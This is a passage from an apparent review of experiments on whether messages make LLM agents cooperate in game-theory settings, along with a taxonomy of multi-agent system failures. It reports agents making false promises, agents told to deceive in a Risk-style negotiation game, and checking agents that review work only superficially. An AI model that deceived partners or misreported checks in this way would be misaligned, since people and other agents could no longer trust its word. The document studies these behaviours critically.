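| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, use the same four numbers in a different order:

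| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, the best choice depends on what the other player does. If the other player hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns $5q$ on average and hunting hare earns $3q + (1-q)$, so stag is better when $q$ is above one third.

The public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to a group. In Madmoun and Lahlou's version, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally, so a player gets back 0.4 tokens for each one it gives. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything and 20 if nobody gives. If one player gives nothing while the other three give everything, it ends with 44 and they end with 24 each. The dilemma exists only while the multiplier is above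 1 and below the number of players (*Corrupted by Reasoning*, 2025).

### Why theory expects more from talk in the Stag Hunt

In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a promise to cooperate carries no information, because a self-interested player would make it whether or not it meant to cooperate. The Stag Hunt has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, both players hunting stag or both hunting hare, and their main problem is to settle on the same one. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) describes cheap talk as a way to choose among several equilibria.

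Even in the Stag Hunt, the exact payoffs affect how believable a promise is. In the table above, a hare hunter earns 3 if the other player hunts stag and 1 if not, so a player who plans to hunt hare still gains by promising to hunt stag. If a hare were worth the same whatever the other player did, nobody would gain from a false promise, and promises would be easier to believe.

Repetition makes the Prisoner's Dilemma more like the Stag Hunt. Suppose that after each round the game continues with probability $\delta$, and that one defection ends cooperation for good. Cooperating throughout is then at least as good as defecting now if

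$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least one half. Lasting cooperation becomes a second equilibrium, and talk can help players reach it. If everyone knows which round is the last, the argument fails. Defecting is best in the last round, so a promise to cooperate there is worthless, which makes defecting best in the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction.

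People do not follow the theory closely. According to *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), communication is one of the strongest aids to cooperation in experiments with people, largely because discussion leads them to make commitments that they keep.

### One word before a Stag Hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou tested a Stag Hunt with four players. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10 points. If anyone hunted hare, the stag hunters earned nothing and each hare hunter earned 3. An agent that thinks each of the other three will hunt stag with probability $q$ should join them only if $10q^3 > 3$, or $q$ is above about 0.67. In the version with messages, every agent broadcast a single word to the group before each choice.

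| Group | No messages | One word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of models from the same family | 52.2% | 100% |

The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024. The agents soon settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Words such as "together" worked less well, probably because they do not name an action.

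Theory predicts this result, and hare hunters in this version had no reason to lie. But adding the channel also added an instruction to the prompt, which told agents in the message phase to send a message that would help them coordinate with the others. A control with the instruction but no channel would show how much of the rise came from the instruction.

Madmoun and Lahlou also added messages to a ten-round public goods game in which players could spend tokens to punish each other. Each token spent took three from its target. With a multiplier of 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. They write that agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. The fall in payoffs must come from punishment, because exploitation only moves tokens between players and every contribution increases the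 group's total. With or without messages, players earned less on average than the 200 tokens each would have kept if nobody had contributed or punished.

With a multiplier of 4, contributions rose from 55% to 100%. A group of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview, all from 2024) went from no cooperation to full cooperation. Madmoun and Lahlou take this as evidence that leading models still struggle with social dilemmas when they can't communicate. But with four players and a multiplier of 4, a player gets back every token it gives, so it loses nothing by contributing and there is no dilemma. The payoffs are also puzzling, because the paper reports 480 tokens per player under full contribution, while ten such rounds should yield 800.

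Text can also make agents less cooperative. In another experiment, agents first played shorter games, and Claude Opus 4.1 summarised each one as a strategic lesson for the next. Several lessons recommended defecting early. Agents given these lessons earned 153.6 tokens in the final public goods game, while agents that had played the same games but received bland advice earned 251.1.

### The same models in both games

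Lorè and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two-player games. Pairs of agents running on the same small open model played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. The prompts showed the payoffs but not the game's name, and labelled the options A and B. In half of the games, the agents exchanged one-sentence messages before choosing in each round. The table gives the cooperation rate in percent, averaged over six settings, such as business or international relations.

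| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, no messages | With messages | Stag Hunt, no messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.7 | 90.5 | 47.9 | 92.4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48.3 | 75.6 | 57.2 | 85.7 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 | 79.8 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.8 | 82.3 | 90.9 | 92.3 |
| Average | 58.6 | 82.1 | 70.6 | 89.1 |

Messages added 23 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 18 in the Stag Hunt, although theory predicts that talk helps more in the Stag Hunt. Because the games had no known end, cooperation can be an equilibrium in both, so the result does not refute the theory. Falcon and Gemma also hunted stag so often without messages that they had little room to improve.

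The results of a third game in the study, Harmony, are harder to explain by strategy. Cooperating earns 5 or 3 and defecting earns 1 or 0, so a self-interested player should cooperate without any reassurance. The models cooperated in only 70.5% of moves without messages and 89.9% with them, about the same gain as in the Stag Hunt. Some of the effect of messages must therefore be unrelated to trust between players. Qwen and Granite, which gained most, had mostly been switching between A and B from round to round, and messages reduced this.

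### Public and private messages

In games with more than two players, the researcher can also choose who reads each message. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had five copies of a model play a public goods game for 20 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. Depending on the condition, agents could send no messages, one public message per round, one private message to a single agent, or both. Most of the models dated from 2024 and 2025.

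Any contribution above zero counts as cooperation in the study, so an agent that gives one token out of 20 is counted the same as one that gives all 20. The table therefore shows the cooperation rate in percent, followed by the average number of tokens given.

| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 (10.0) | 100 (16.6) | 100 (20.0) | 100 (19.9) |
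| GPT-4o | 99.5 (10.0) | 100 (10.0) | 100 (12.4) | 100 (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 (9.7) | 98 (13.5) | 100 (15.1) | 100 (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5 (5.6) | 31.5 (3.3) | 99.5 (15.0) | 93 (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5 (0.4) | 77.5 (12.2) | 95 (19.0) | 95 (19.0) |
| Qwen Plus | 0 (0.0) | 15.5 (1.2) | 55.5 (5.3) | 62 (5.7) |
| Average | 59 (5.9) | 70 (9.5) | 92 (14.5) | 92 (14.7) |

The average cooperation rate rose from 59% to 92% with public messages, and adding a private channel did not raise it further. The average token contribution rose by a larger proportion, more than doubling. Claude cooperated in every round with or without messages, but its contribution rose from half its tokens to all of them with public messages.

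Grok changed the most when it could send messages, going from almost no contributions to nearly full ones. Qwen reached only 62% with both channels, gave fewer than 6 tokens on average, and often promised more than it gave. The researchers flagged 20.3% of its promises as false with both channels and 33.5% with public messages alone. They conclude that communication helps willing agents coordinate but does not make unwilling agents cooperate. This fits Qwen's results, but Grok had looked just as unwilling before it could send messages.

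Private messages alone worked less well, with an average of 70%, and Gemini cooperated less with them (31.5%) than with no messages (55.5%). Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages allow side deals and unenforceable promises, whereas public ones create norms. A simpler reason may account for much of the average difference, since a public message reaches four agents and a private one reaches only one, so each agent learns less about the group's intentions from private messages.

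The fall for Gemini is weak evidence, because the study reports the condition without messages twice, with very different results. In a separate baseline experiment, Gemini cooperated in 96% of rounds, DeepSeek in 64% instead of 97%, and Grok in 16% instead of 4.5%. The 40-point gap between Gemini's two baselines is larger than the supposed harm from private messages. Chance may explain the gap, since each condition had only five trials, and so may software errors. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that its own first release had recorded default values as agents' choices. The average over all six models is similar in the two baselines (59% and 63%), so the evidence that public messages help is much stronger than the evidence for the Gemini results.

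Seyedin and colleagues also report, as a main finding, that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish agents. But the groups with a manager could also send messages, and the baseline groups could not. Messages alone raised cooperation to 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen, and Qwen reached 56% to 76% with a manager. Most of the improvement they attribute to punishment may therefore come from the messages.

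Qwen behaved quite differently in groups with other models. In a group with four Claude agents, both message channels and no manager, one Qwen agent kept giving nearly all its tokens for 20 rounds. In mixed groups that included both Qwen and Grok, both drifted toward giving nothing. Each of these groups had only two trials, all with messages, so the study does not show whether Qwen was responding to the Claude agents' messages or to the tokens they gave.

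### A game that ends in war

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested whether messages prevent conflict. In each period, two copies of a model each chose whether to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome for an agent was to attack while the other did nothing, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The prompt gave no numbers, so each agent had to judge what another period of peace was worth.

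The games lasted at most ten periods, but agents did not know this in the basic version. In the version with communication, the agents wrote public messages that both could read from the next period on. Two further versions had no communication. One added a third agent, and the other told the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war, with 20 games per model in each version. The figures for individual models are derived from the published averages and differences.

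| Model | Basic game | Public messages | Three agents | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini | 90 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 30 | 95 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Average | 65 | 42.5 | 81.3 | 100 |

Messages seem to have prevented about a third of the wars. The effect was large for Gemini and GPT-5 Mini, but the difference for GPT-5 was a single game, and Sonnet's games without messages had no wars.

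The timing of the wars does not support Chupilkin's argument that communication lowers the war rate by letting agents signal, reciprocate and build trust. In the version with messages, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, before either agent could have read a message from the other. In the basic version, 51 of 52 wars began in the first period. The two versions therefore differed from the first move, when the only difference between them was that agents in one knew about the public channel. The prospect of communicating may have made agents more peaceful, or the instructions about messages may have suggested that the game was about cooperation.

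The drop in wars came from simultaneous attacks, which fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks rose from 25 to 27. Chupilkin infers that messages are especially good at preventing mutual first strikes, but the same pattern would also appear if each agent simply attacked less often. About half of all agents attacked in the basic game and a quarter did with messages. When each agent attacks less often, the chance of two attacks in the same period falls even faster.

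The messages differed greatly between models. GPT-5 proposed rules, such as announcing any attack one period in advance. It was also the most openly aggressive, and 48.6% of its messages argued for or announced an attack. GPT-5 Mini repeated a simple pledge to do nothing and asked the other agent to do the same. Sonnet wrote about partnership and trust, and Gemini argued that both sides would gain from a longer game. A peaceful ten-period game produces twenty messages, while an immediate war produces only two, so the messages from the less warlike models come mostly from agents that were already cooperating.

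### One-shot and repeated play

The clearest theoretical prediction is that messages should have no effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but none of these four studies used a one-round game. Chupilkin's game is the closest because most wars began immediately, though its agents expected more periods. His version with a known end would also have been a good test, since promises should have no effect in it, but its agents could not send messages.

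*Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) compared messages in one-shot and repeated games. English messages in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 651 characters in one-shot games and 683 in repeated ones, although GPT-4o often wrote less when it knew the number of rounds. Message length is weak evidence of whether communication made agents more cooperative.

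Cooperation can also decline over repeated play. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models cooperated more easily in early rounds than in later ones and often became unforgiving after a defection. Short games may therefore overstate how much models would cooperate in longer ones. Seyedin and colleagues ran the longest games of the four studies, at 20 rounds. Cooperation by Qwen and Grok declined in their mixed groups, which shows that messages did not always prevent this pattern.

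### Differences between model families

Claude models were consistently cooperative without messages, giving half their tokens in the public goods game and never attacking in the basic conflict game. Other families were less consistent. The small Qwen model in Lorè and colleagues' games gained the most from messages, while Qwen Plus remained the least cooperative model in Seyedin and colleagues' study. Without messages, GPT-4o contributed in nearly every round of that study, but the group containing GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview in Madmoun and Lahlou's game gave nothing, even though giving was free. *Corrupted by Reasoning* reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, so the presence of o1-preview may partly explain that result.

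The type of game matters too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes models as surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma and less successful in games that require coordination. Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups fit this description, since they never hunted stag together without messages, but Lorè and colleagues' models cooperated more often in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The results may differ because four models that must all choose correctly face a much harder problem than two copies of one model.

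### Whether models recognise the game

Models' training text includes many discussions of these games, so a model may recognise one and give the answer it has seen most often. Madmoun and Lahlou's prompts make this easy by naming the Stag Hunt and describing the word that agents send as non-binding "cheap talk", the term textbooks use to explain how players can coordinate on the stag. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a confound that its own prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and stated the game's equilibrium.

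Leaving a game's name out of the prompt does not prevent agents from recognizing it. Chupilkin's prompt named no game, but when agents knew there would be ten periods, a Gemini agent wrote that it would use backward induction and reasoned from the last period to the first. All 80 of these games ended in war, 60 of them in the first period, as in the textbook solution. Even Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic game, attacked at some point in every one of these games. The agents may have recalled the textbook solution or derived it, and their written reasoning would look much the same either way.

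*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they adapted to unfamiliar opponents in its tournaments and each model family showed a distinct style. The styles are the weakest evidence, since models trained on different text could also memorise different habits.

Disguising a game is a better way to separate recall from reasoning. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) rewrote the rules of tic-tac-toe to look like those of another game. In one heavily disguised version, a Gemini 3.1 model recognised tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its games but still played almost perfectly. It evidently did not need to recognise the game to play it well, at least when the rules gave it everything it needed. The same test has not settled whether models rely on recall or reasoning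 in cooperation games, where playing well depends on a guess about the other player.

Recognition of the best move explains little about the small models' choices in Lorè and colleagues' study. A model that had identified the best move in the Harmony game would have chosen it every time, but Qwen chose it in only 50.1% of moves without messages. After messages, Qwen chose it in 94.4% of moves, although the best move was the same.

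## What the messages in games do, and whether they are true

Messages raised cooperation in most of these games, including Harmony, where a self-interested player would cooperate without them. One explanation is that the receiver learns the sender's intentions from what the sender writes, in which case it matters whether the messages are true. Another is that added text on any subject makes a model's choice more stable.

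### When a costless promise is believable

Game theorists call a promise self-committing if the sender would want to keep it once the receiver believed it, and self-signalling if a sender who did not mean to keep it would gain nothing from being believed. The receiver should believe a costless promise that has both properties.

Let $u(a,b)$ be the sender's payoff from playing $a$ when the receiver plays $b$, where $C$ means cooperating or hunting stag and $D$ means defecting or hunting hare. Suppose the receiver plays $C$ if it believes the promise and $D$ if it does not. A promise to play $C$ then has the two properties if

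$$\text{self-committing: } u(C,C) \geq u(D,C) \qquad \text{self-signalling: } u(D,D) \geq u(D,C)$$

| Game | Payoff if believed: keep the promise / break it | Payoff of a sender set on $D$: not believed / believed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 / 5 | 1 / 5 |
| Stag Hunt, hare worth 3 or 1 | 5 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| Stag Hunt, hare always worth 2 | 4 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

A promise to cooperate is neither self-committing nor self-signalling in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, but it is both in a Stag Hunt where a hare is always worth the same. If a hare is worth more when the other player hunts stag, the promise is still self-committing but no longer self-signalling, because a player who plans to hunt hare also gains from being believed. However, a player hunts hare only if it doubts that the other will hunt stag. Only players who expect promises to fail are therefore tempted to lie, and the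 promise is about as believable as the players already think promises are.

### Steadier play, and two models that alternate

Lorè and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether messages make agents' play steadier. Their four small models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Harmony and Snowdrift. In Snowdrift, each player does best by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects. The researchers used six framings and ran 100 pairs of players for each combination of model, game and framing, both with and without messages, for a total of 19,200 pairs. They measured how often an agent changed its move from one round to the next.

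Messages cut this switching rate from 63.8% to 18.9% on average. The rate clearly fell in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, and clearly rose in five, all with framings about friends or colleagues. An agent that always defects also counts as steady, but most agents settled on cooperation. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 42% to 72% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by 26 to 27 percentage points in the other games.

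The average hides a large difference between models. The table gives switching rates in percent, averaged over the four games.

| Model | No messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94 | 11 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92 | 18 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37 | 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32 | 17 |

For Falcon and Gemma together, messages lowered the rate by only about 11 points. Most of the average effect comes from Qwen and Granite, which alternated almost perfectly without messages. 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their move at all nine opportunities. A player that cooperates at random with a fixed probability $p$ switches with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half.

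The alternation was not a reply to the other player's moves. In Harmony and Snowdrift, most of the pairs that alternated perfectly did so together, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. Two players who copied each other would keep cooperating once both had cooperated. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating the last letter they wrote. They did not test this by swapping the labels or the order of the options.

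An agent that alternates between cooperating and defecting cooperates half the time, so switching to constant cooperation nearly doubles its cooperation rate. This would explain why Qwen's rate rose by 42 to 47 points in all four games, even though the reasons to believe a promise differ greatly between the games.

An average over many agents can miss the alternation, because it stays flat if half the agents cooperate in odd rounds and half in even rounds. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) measured steadiness by how smoothly the average cooperation rate changed over a Prisoner's Dilemma. By that measure, messages clearly made Qwen steadier in five of six framings and Falcon in three.

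### Swapped, irrelevant and misattributed messages

The later study prompted agents not to reveal their choice of move in their messages. Agents could express goodwill but were not supposed to promise anything specific, so the study cannot show whether they keep promises. It does test whether the content of a message matters.

For this, Lorè and colleagues took records of finished games with messages and replaced only the latest message before each move. They then read the probability that the model gave to each option. If an agent chooses A with probability $p_t$ in one round and $p_{t+1}$ in the next, the chance that the two moves differ is

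$$p_t(1-p_{t+1}) + (1-p_t)p_{t+1} = (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 + p_t(1-p_t) + p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})$$

The squared term on the right measures how far the agent's leaning drifts between rounds, and the other terms measure its uncertainty within each round. If the probabilities are 0.9 in one round and 0.7 in the next, the chance of a switch is 0.34, with 0.04 from drift and 0.30 from uncertainty.

The table shows by how many points each text lowered the expected switching rate, compared with having no latest message. Negative numbers mean more switching. The irrelevant text consisted of plain facts, for example that grass is green and seven is odd.

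| Text before the move | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Agent's own message, shown as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Agent's own message, shown as its own | 4.7 | 1.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Partner's message, shown as the agent's own | 4.4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, shown as the partner's | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

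Falcon responded about as well to irrelevant text as to a real message, which supports the view that any text is enough to produce the effect. Qwen responded more to real messages. Irrelevant text made Qwen more certain within each round but reduced its drift between rounds by less than one point, while a real message reduced it by about four.

Even for Qwen, the message did not have to come from the partner, since the agent's own message had the same effect when the prompt attributed it to the partner. Agents in a pair run on the same model and probably write similar sentences, so this swap may have changed little. Still, the result suggests that the message contained nothing specific about the partner.

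Irrelevant text attributed to the partner increased switching in all four models. Lorè and colleagues count this as evidence that content matters, because switching was 5 to 21 points lower with a real message than with irrelevant text. For Gemma and Granite, however, the whole gap comes from the increase caused by irrelevant text, since a real message did not reduce switching.

Granite's result is the most puzzling, because messages had reduced its switching by 73.5 points in actual play. The replay keeps all the earlier messages and the messaging instructions in the prompt, and these may account for the reduction. The test therefore measures the effect of adding one more message to an ongoing exchange.

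A second experiment gives better evidence that agents take account of what a message means. The researchers set the partner's last move to cooperation or defection and followed it with a message announcing either a mutually beneficial aim or a selfish one. Compared with the mutually beneficial message, the selfish one raised Gemma's expected switching by 11.9 points after cooperation and lowered it by 24.3 points after defection. Granite showed the same reversal, while for Qwen the differences were under 4 points. A selfish message probably makes an agent surer of its reply to a partner that has just defected and less sure of its reply to one that has just cooperated. Text that only made the model's choices more stable would not have opposite effects depending on the partner's last move.

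### Removing one direction from the activations

The researchers also looked for the effect of the messages inside Qwen and Falcon during the Prisoner's Dilemma. At each layer tested, they averaged the hidden states that followed the friendly message and those that followed the selfish one. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $d$. They then had the models play whole games while the software removed the part of the hidden state $h$ that lay along $d$ whenever an agent chose a move:

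$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

Removal at layer 18 or earlier did not make play less steady. Removal at layer 22 of 28 raised Qwen's switching rate from 6% to 70%, and removal at layer 20 raised Falcon's by 58 percentage points. Qwen stayed confident in each choice, so it had returned to something like its old alternation instead of choosing at random.

Steady play in these two models therefore depends on something in the late layers that lies along this direction. It is less clear that this is the meaning of the messages. The friendly message also favours option A and the selfish one option B, so the direction may partly represent the next letter to write. The researchers did not repeat the whole-game test with a randomly chosen direction removed, so removing other directions at these layers might be as disruptive.

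### Announcements that the software reverses

Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, studied what happens when agents cannot rely on what others announce. Groups of two, three or five copies of one model played a Stag Hunt. The agents spoke in a fixed order, each announcing "stag" or "hare" with a one-sentence reason, and later speakers could read the earlier announcements and reasons. If enough agents chose stag, each agent who chose it earned 4 points; otherwise those agents earned nothing. Choosing hare always earned 2 points. The seven models included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

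On some agents' turns, the software reversed the announced move and had the model write a new reason to match. The other agents did not know this. The reversed move also counted as the agent's actual move.

With five agents and three stag hunters needed, groups succeeded in 97.2% of rounds when the software altered one agent's choice and in 12.3% when it altered four. Most of this drop came directly from the altered choices. If all five agents choose stag, the hunt still succeeds when the software reverses two choices, because three hunters remain, but it fails when the software reverses three. Judged by the agents' original choices, the success rate fell only from 97.2% to 77.8%.

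Only the smaller decline could reflect a loss of trust. Liu and colleagues compared the honest agents' choices with a simple rule, which treats the share of stag announcements so far as the probability that each other agent will hunt stag. An agent following the rule hunts stag if that probability reaches the threshold for its group. In a group of five, the threshold is about 0.39, which gives an even chance that at least two of the other four will hunt stag. The rule matched 83% of honest choices over all settings, from 62% for Llama to 90% for GPT-5.2. Following the rule means taking every announcement at face value, and most models apparently did much the same. But almost any sensible rule will score well if nearly every agent announces and chooses stag.

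The honest agents may have trusted the group too much. With four altered agents in the group, they averaged 1.44 points per turn, less than the guaranteed 2 points for hunting hare. The prompt told them to help the group coordinate on the best outcome, which may have kept them hunting stag.

The study shows less about false messages than its title suggests. The reversed move was the one that counted, so the announcements accurately described what happened and misrepresented only the model's first choice. The altered agents are therefore closer to partners who make mistakes than to liars. Testing the effect of lies would require changing the announcement but not the move. The five-agent setting also had no comparison groups without altered agents, so the size of any loss of trust is uncertain.

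### Deals in a game that only one player can win

In *Cooperate to Compete*, agents make specific promises and can break them, because no rule enforces a deal. Four players fight over a map adapted from the board game Risk, and the first to hold two secretly assigned regions wins. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages. Players can also send each other troops. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

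The researchers changed one player's instructions and replayed the same 162 starting positions. Another model used that player's private notes to judge whether it had deceived anyone. Software checked later moves to see whether the player had kept its agreements.

| Change for one player | Games won (%) | Conversations with deception (%) | Agreements kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 21.1 | 70.6 |
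| No conversations | 12.3 | | |
| Keep to one partner | 16.7 | 7.4 | 77.0 |
| Seek troops from others | 30.9 | 22.9 | 69.6 |
| Ask for better deals | 30.9 | 30.3 | 63.9 |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7 | 83.0 | 62.2 |

A player cut off from conversation won about half as often, while its opponents could still make deals with each other. Talk helps a player in this game partly by allowing coalitions against those left out, so the result does not show that talk makes the group more cooperative.

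The instruction to deceive quadrupled the rate of deception but lowered the share of kept agreements by only 8 points, so most of the extra deception must have been about something other than whether the player would keep its word. The player was told to convince others that moves in its favour were also good for them. Its higher win rate suggests that the other agents acted on what it told them, though the instruction may have changed its play in other ways. Seeking troops raised the win rate almost as much with hardly any more deception, so lying was not necessary to benefit from conversation.

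A broken agreement also does not prove that a player lied, because the player may have meant to keep it before the board changed. Players who stayed with one partner kept more of their agreements, as theory predicts when partners expect to meet again. But their instructions were to return to the same partner every turn regardless of circumstances, which is close to an order to be loyal.

Forty people also played against the agents in 82 games. They kept 65.4% of their agreements, compared with 70.2% for the agents in matched games, a difference that could be due to chance. People were much more careful about what they promised, offering troops in about one deal in sixteen, while the agents did so in more than one in three. The people won 41.5% of their games and the agents 22.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, won 44.6%. It deceived others in 31.2% of conversations and kept 77.7% of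 its agreements, both higher than the average agent.

### People who talk to a model before playing

It is easier to see whose behaviour the messages change when one player is a person. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. After every round there was an 80% chance of another. With these payoffs, a 35% chance would have been enough to make lasting cooperation an equilibrium, so a promise to cooperate could be self-committing.

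People playing with GPT-5.2 cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% with one chat before each game and 85% with a chat before every round. The groups with and without chat played at different universities, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% of games or more, with or without chat. The messages changed the behavior of the people, who had not known what to expect from the model. When cooperation broke down without chat, the person had almost always defected first.

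The messages were mostly true. Across people and the model combined, speakers who said they would cooperate if the other player did so kept their word in 94% to 98% of the cases where the other player cooperated. Speakers who threatened to punish a defection did so in only half of the 108 cases where the other player defected. Punishing means defecting, which immediately earns more whatever the other player does but puts later cooperation at risk. A speaker may therefore want the other player to believe a threat without wanting to carry it out.

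### Intentions or added text

GPT-5.2 hardly needed messages to cooperate, whereas the small models changed their play when messages appeared. Much of the small models' gain seems to come from the added text itself, because the gain is just as large in games where trust is irrelevant, and plain facts worked as well for Falcon as a partner's message. The conflict game also supports this reading, since wars became rarer there before anyone had read a message.

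The other reading has better support when messages concern specific actions. In Madmoun and Lahlou's Stag Hunt, four-player groups did better with the word "stag" than with "together", and agents in the conquest game gained or lost according to what they negotiated. Among the small models, the strongest evidence for this reading is that the same selfish sentence had opposite effects depending on what the partner had just done.

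Both readings can be true of one model, and nobody has yet measured how much of its behavior each explains over a whole game. Lorè and colleagues tested irrelevant text only on single moves, in records already full of real messages. A direct test would have agents play entire games under three conditions, receiving in every round a neutral sentence, a real message from the partner, or a message from an unrelated game. If Qwen and Granite stopped alternating in all three conditions, their partners' intentions would explain little of their gains in cooperation.

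## Observations of working systems

Unlike experiments, records of systems doing real or realistic work show which errors arise when nobody has planted any. Researchers usually can't rerun these systems without the peer agents, so they have to infer causes from the logs.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied transcripts of agent teams that wrote programs, solved mathematics problems and did general assistant tasks. Six experts read about 150 transcripts from five software frameworks, with no list of failures in mind, and built one from what they saw. Three annotators then labelled 15 transcripts separately, in rounds of five, and rewrote the definitions together after each round. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where

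$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The figure comes from annotators who had just settled the definitions together. Kappa was 0.79 on two frameworks that were not used to build the list.

OpenAI's o1 model then labelled all 1,642 transcripts, which came from seven frameworks. On transcripts that the experts had also labelled, it matched 94% of their labels. Chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, because most failures are absent from most transcripts. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts had marked.

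| Group | Type of failure | Share of failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7 |
| | Not recognising that the task is finished | 12.4 |
| | Breaking the task's requirements | 11.8 |
| | Losing earlier context | 2.8 |
| | Breaking the agent's assigned role | 1.5 |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2 |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.4 |
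| | Assuming instead of asking | 6.8 |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2 |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9 |
| | Withholding information | 0.85 |
| Checking | Checking wrongly | 9.1 |
| | Checking partly or not at all | 8.2 |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2 |

The three groups account for about 44%, 32% and 24% of the failures. Because these shares add up to 100%, they are shares of the labelled failures and not of the transcripts, each of which can contain several failures. At least three quarters of the transcripts came from three frameworks (AG2, ChatDev and MetaGPT). On the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in the first two groups but 1.56 times as many in the third, so a different mix of frameworks would have given different totals. The models date from early 2025 or before.

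The 32% of failures classed as misalignment overstates how much went wrong between agents. The most common type in this category is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without a second agent. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, which both involve a second agent, together make up less than 3% of all failures. In one of these cases, an agent in charge of a phone app did not tell its supervisor the required username format, the supervisor did not ask, and the login failed repeatedly.

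Weak checking is closely related to error propagation. Cemri and colleagues found that many checking agents checked only whether code compiled or contained comments marking unfinished work, although their prompts asked for a thorough review. A chess program passed ChatDev's reviews despite bugs that appeared as soon as it ran.

The dataset did not grow in its first year. *ToMAS* (2026) found 1,642 transcripts in the public release in August 2026. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) counted 1,242 in one of the release's main files, so studies that use only that file cover about three quarters of the data. The closest thing to a later edition is *MASIF* (2026), which keeps 1,048 transcripts with verifiable outcomes, adds 780 from agents that search the web, and labels failures hidden in the process.

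### Where conformity would appear in the list

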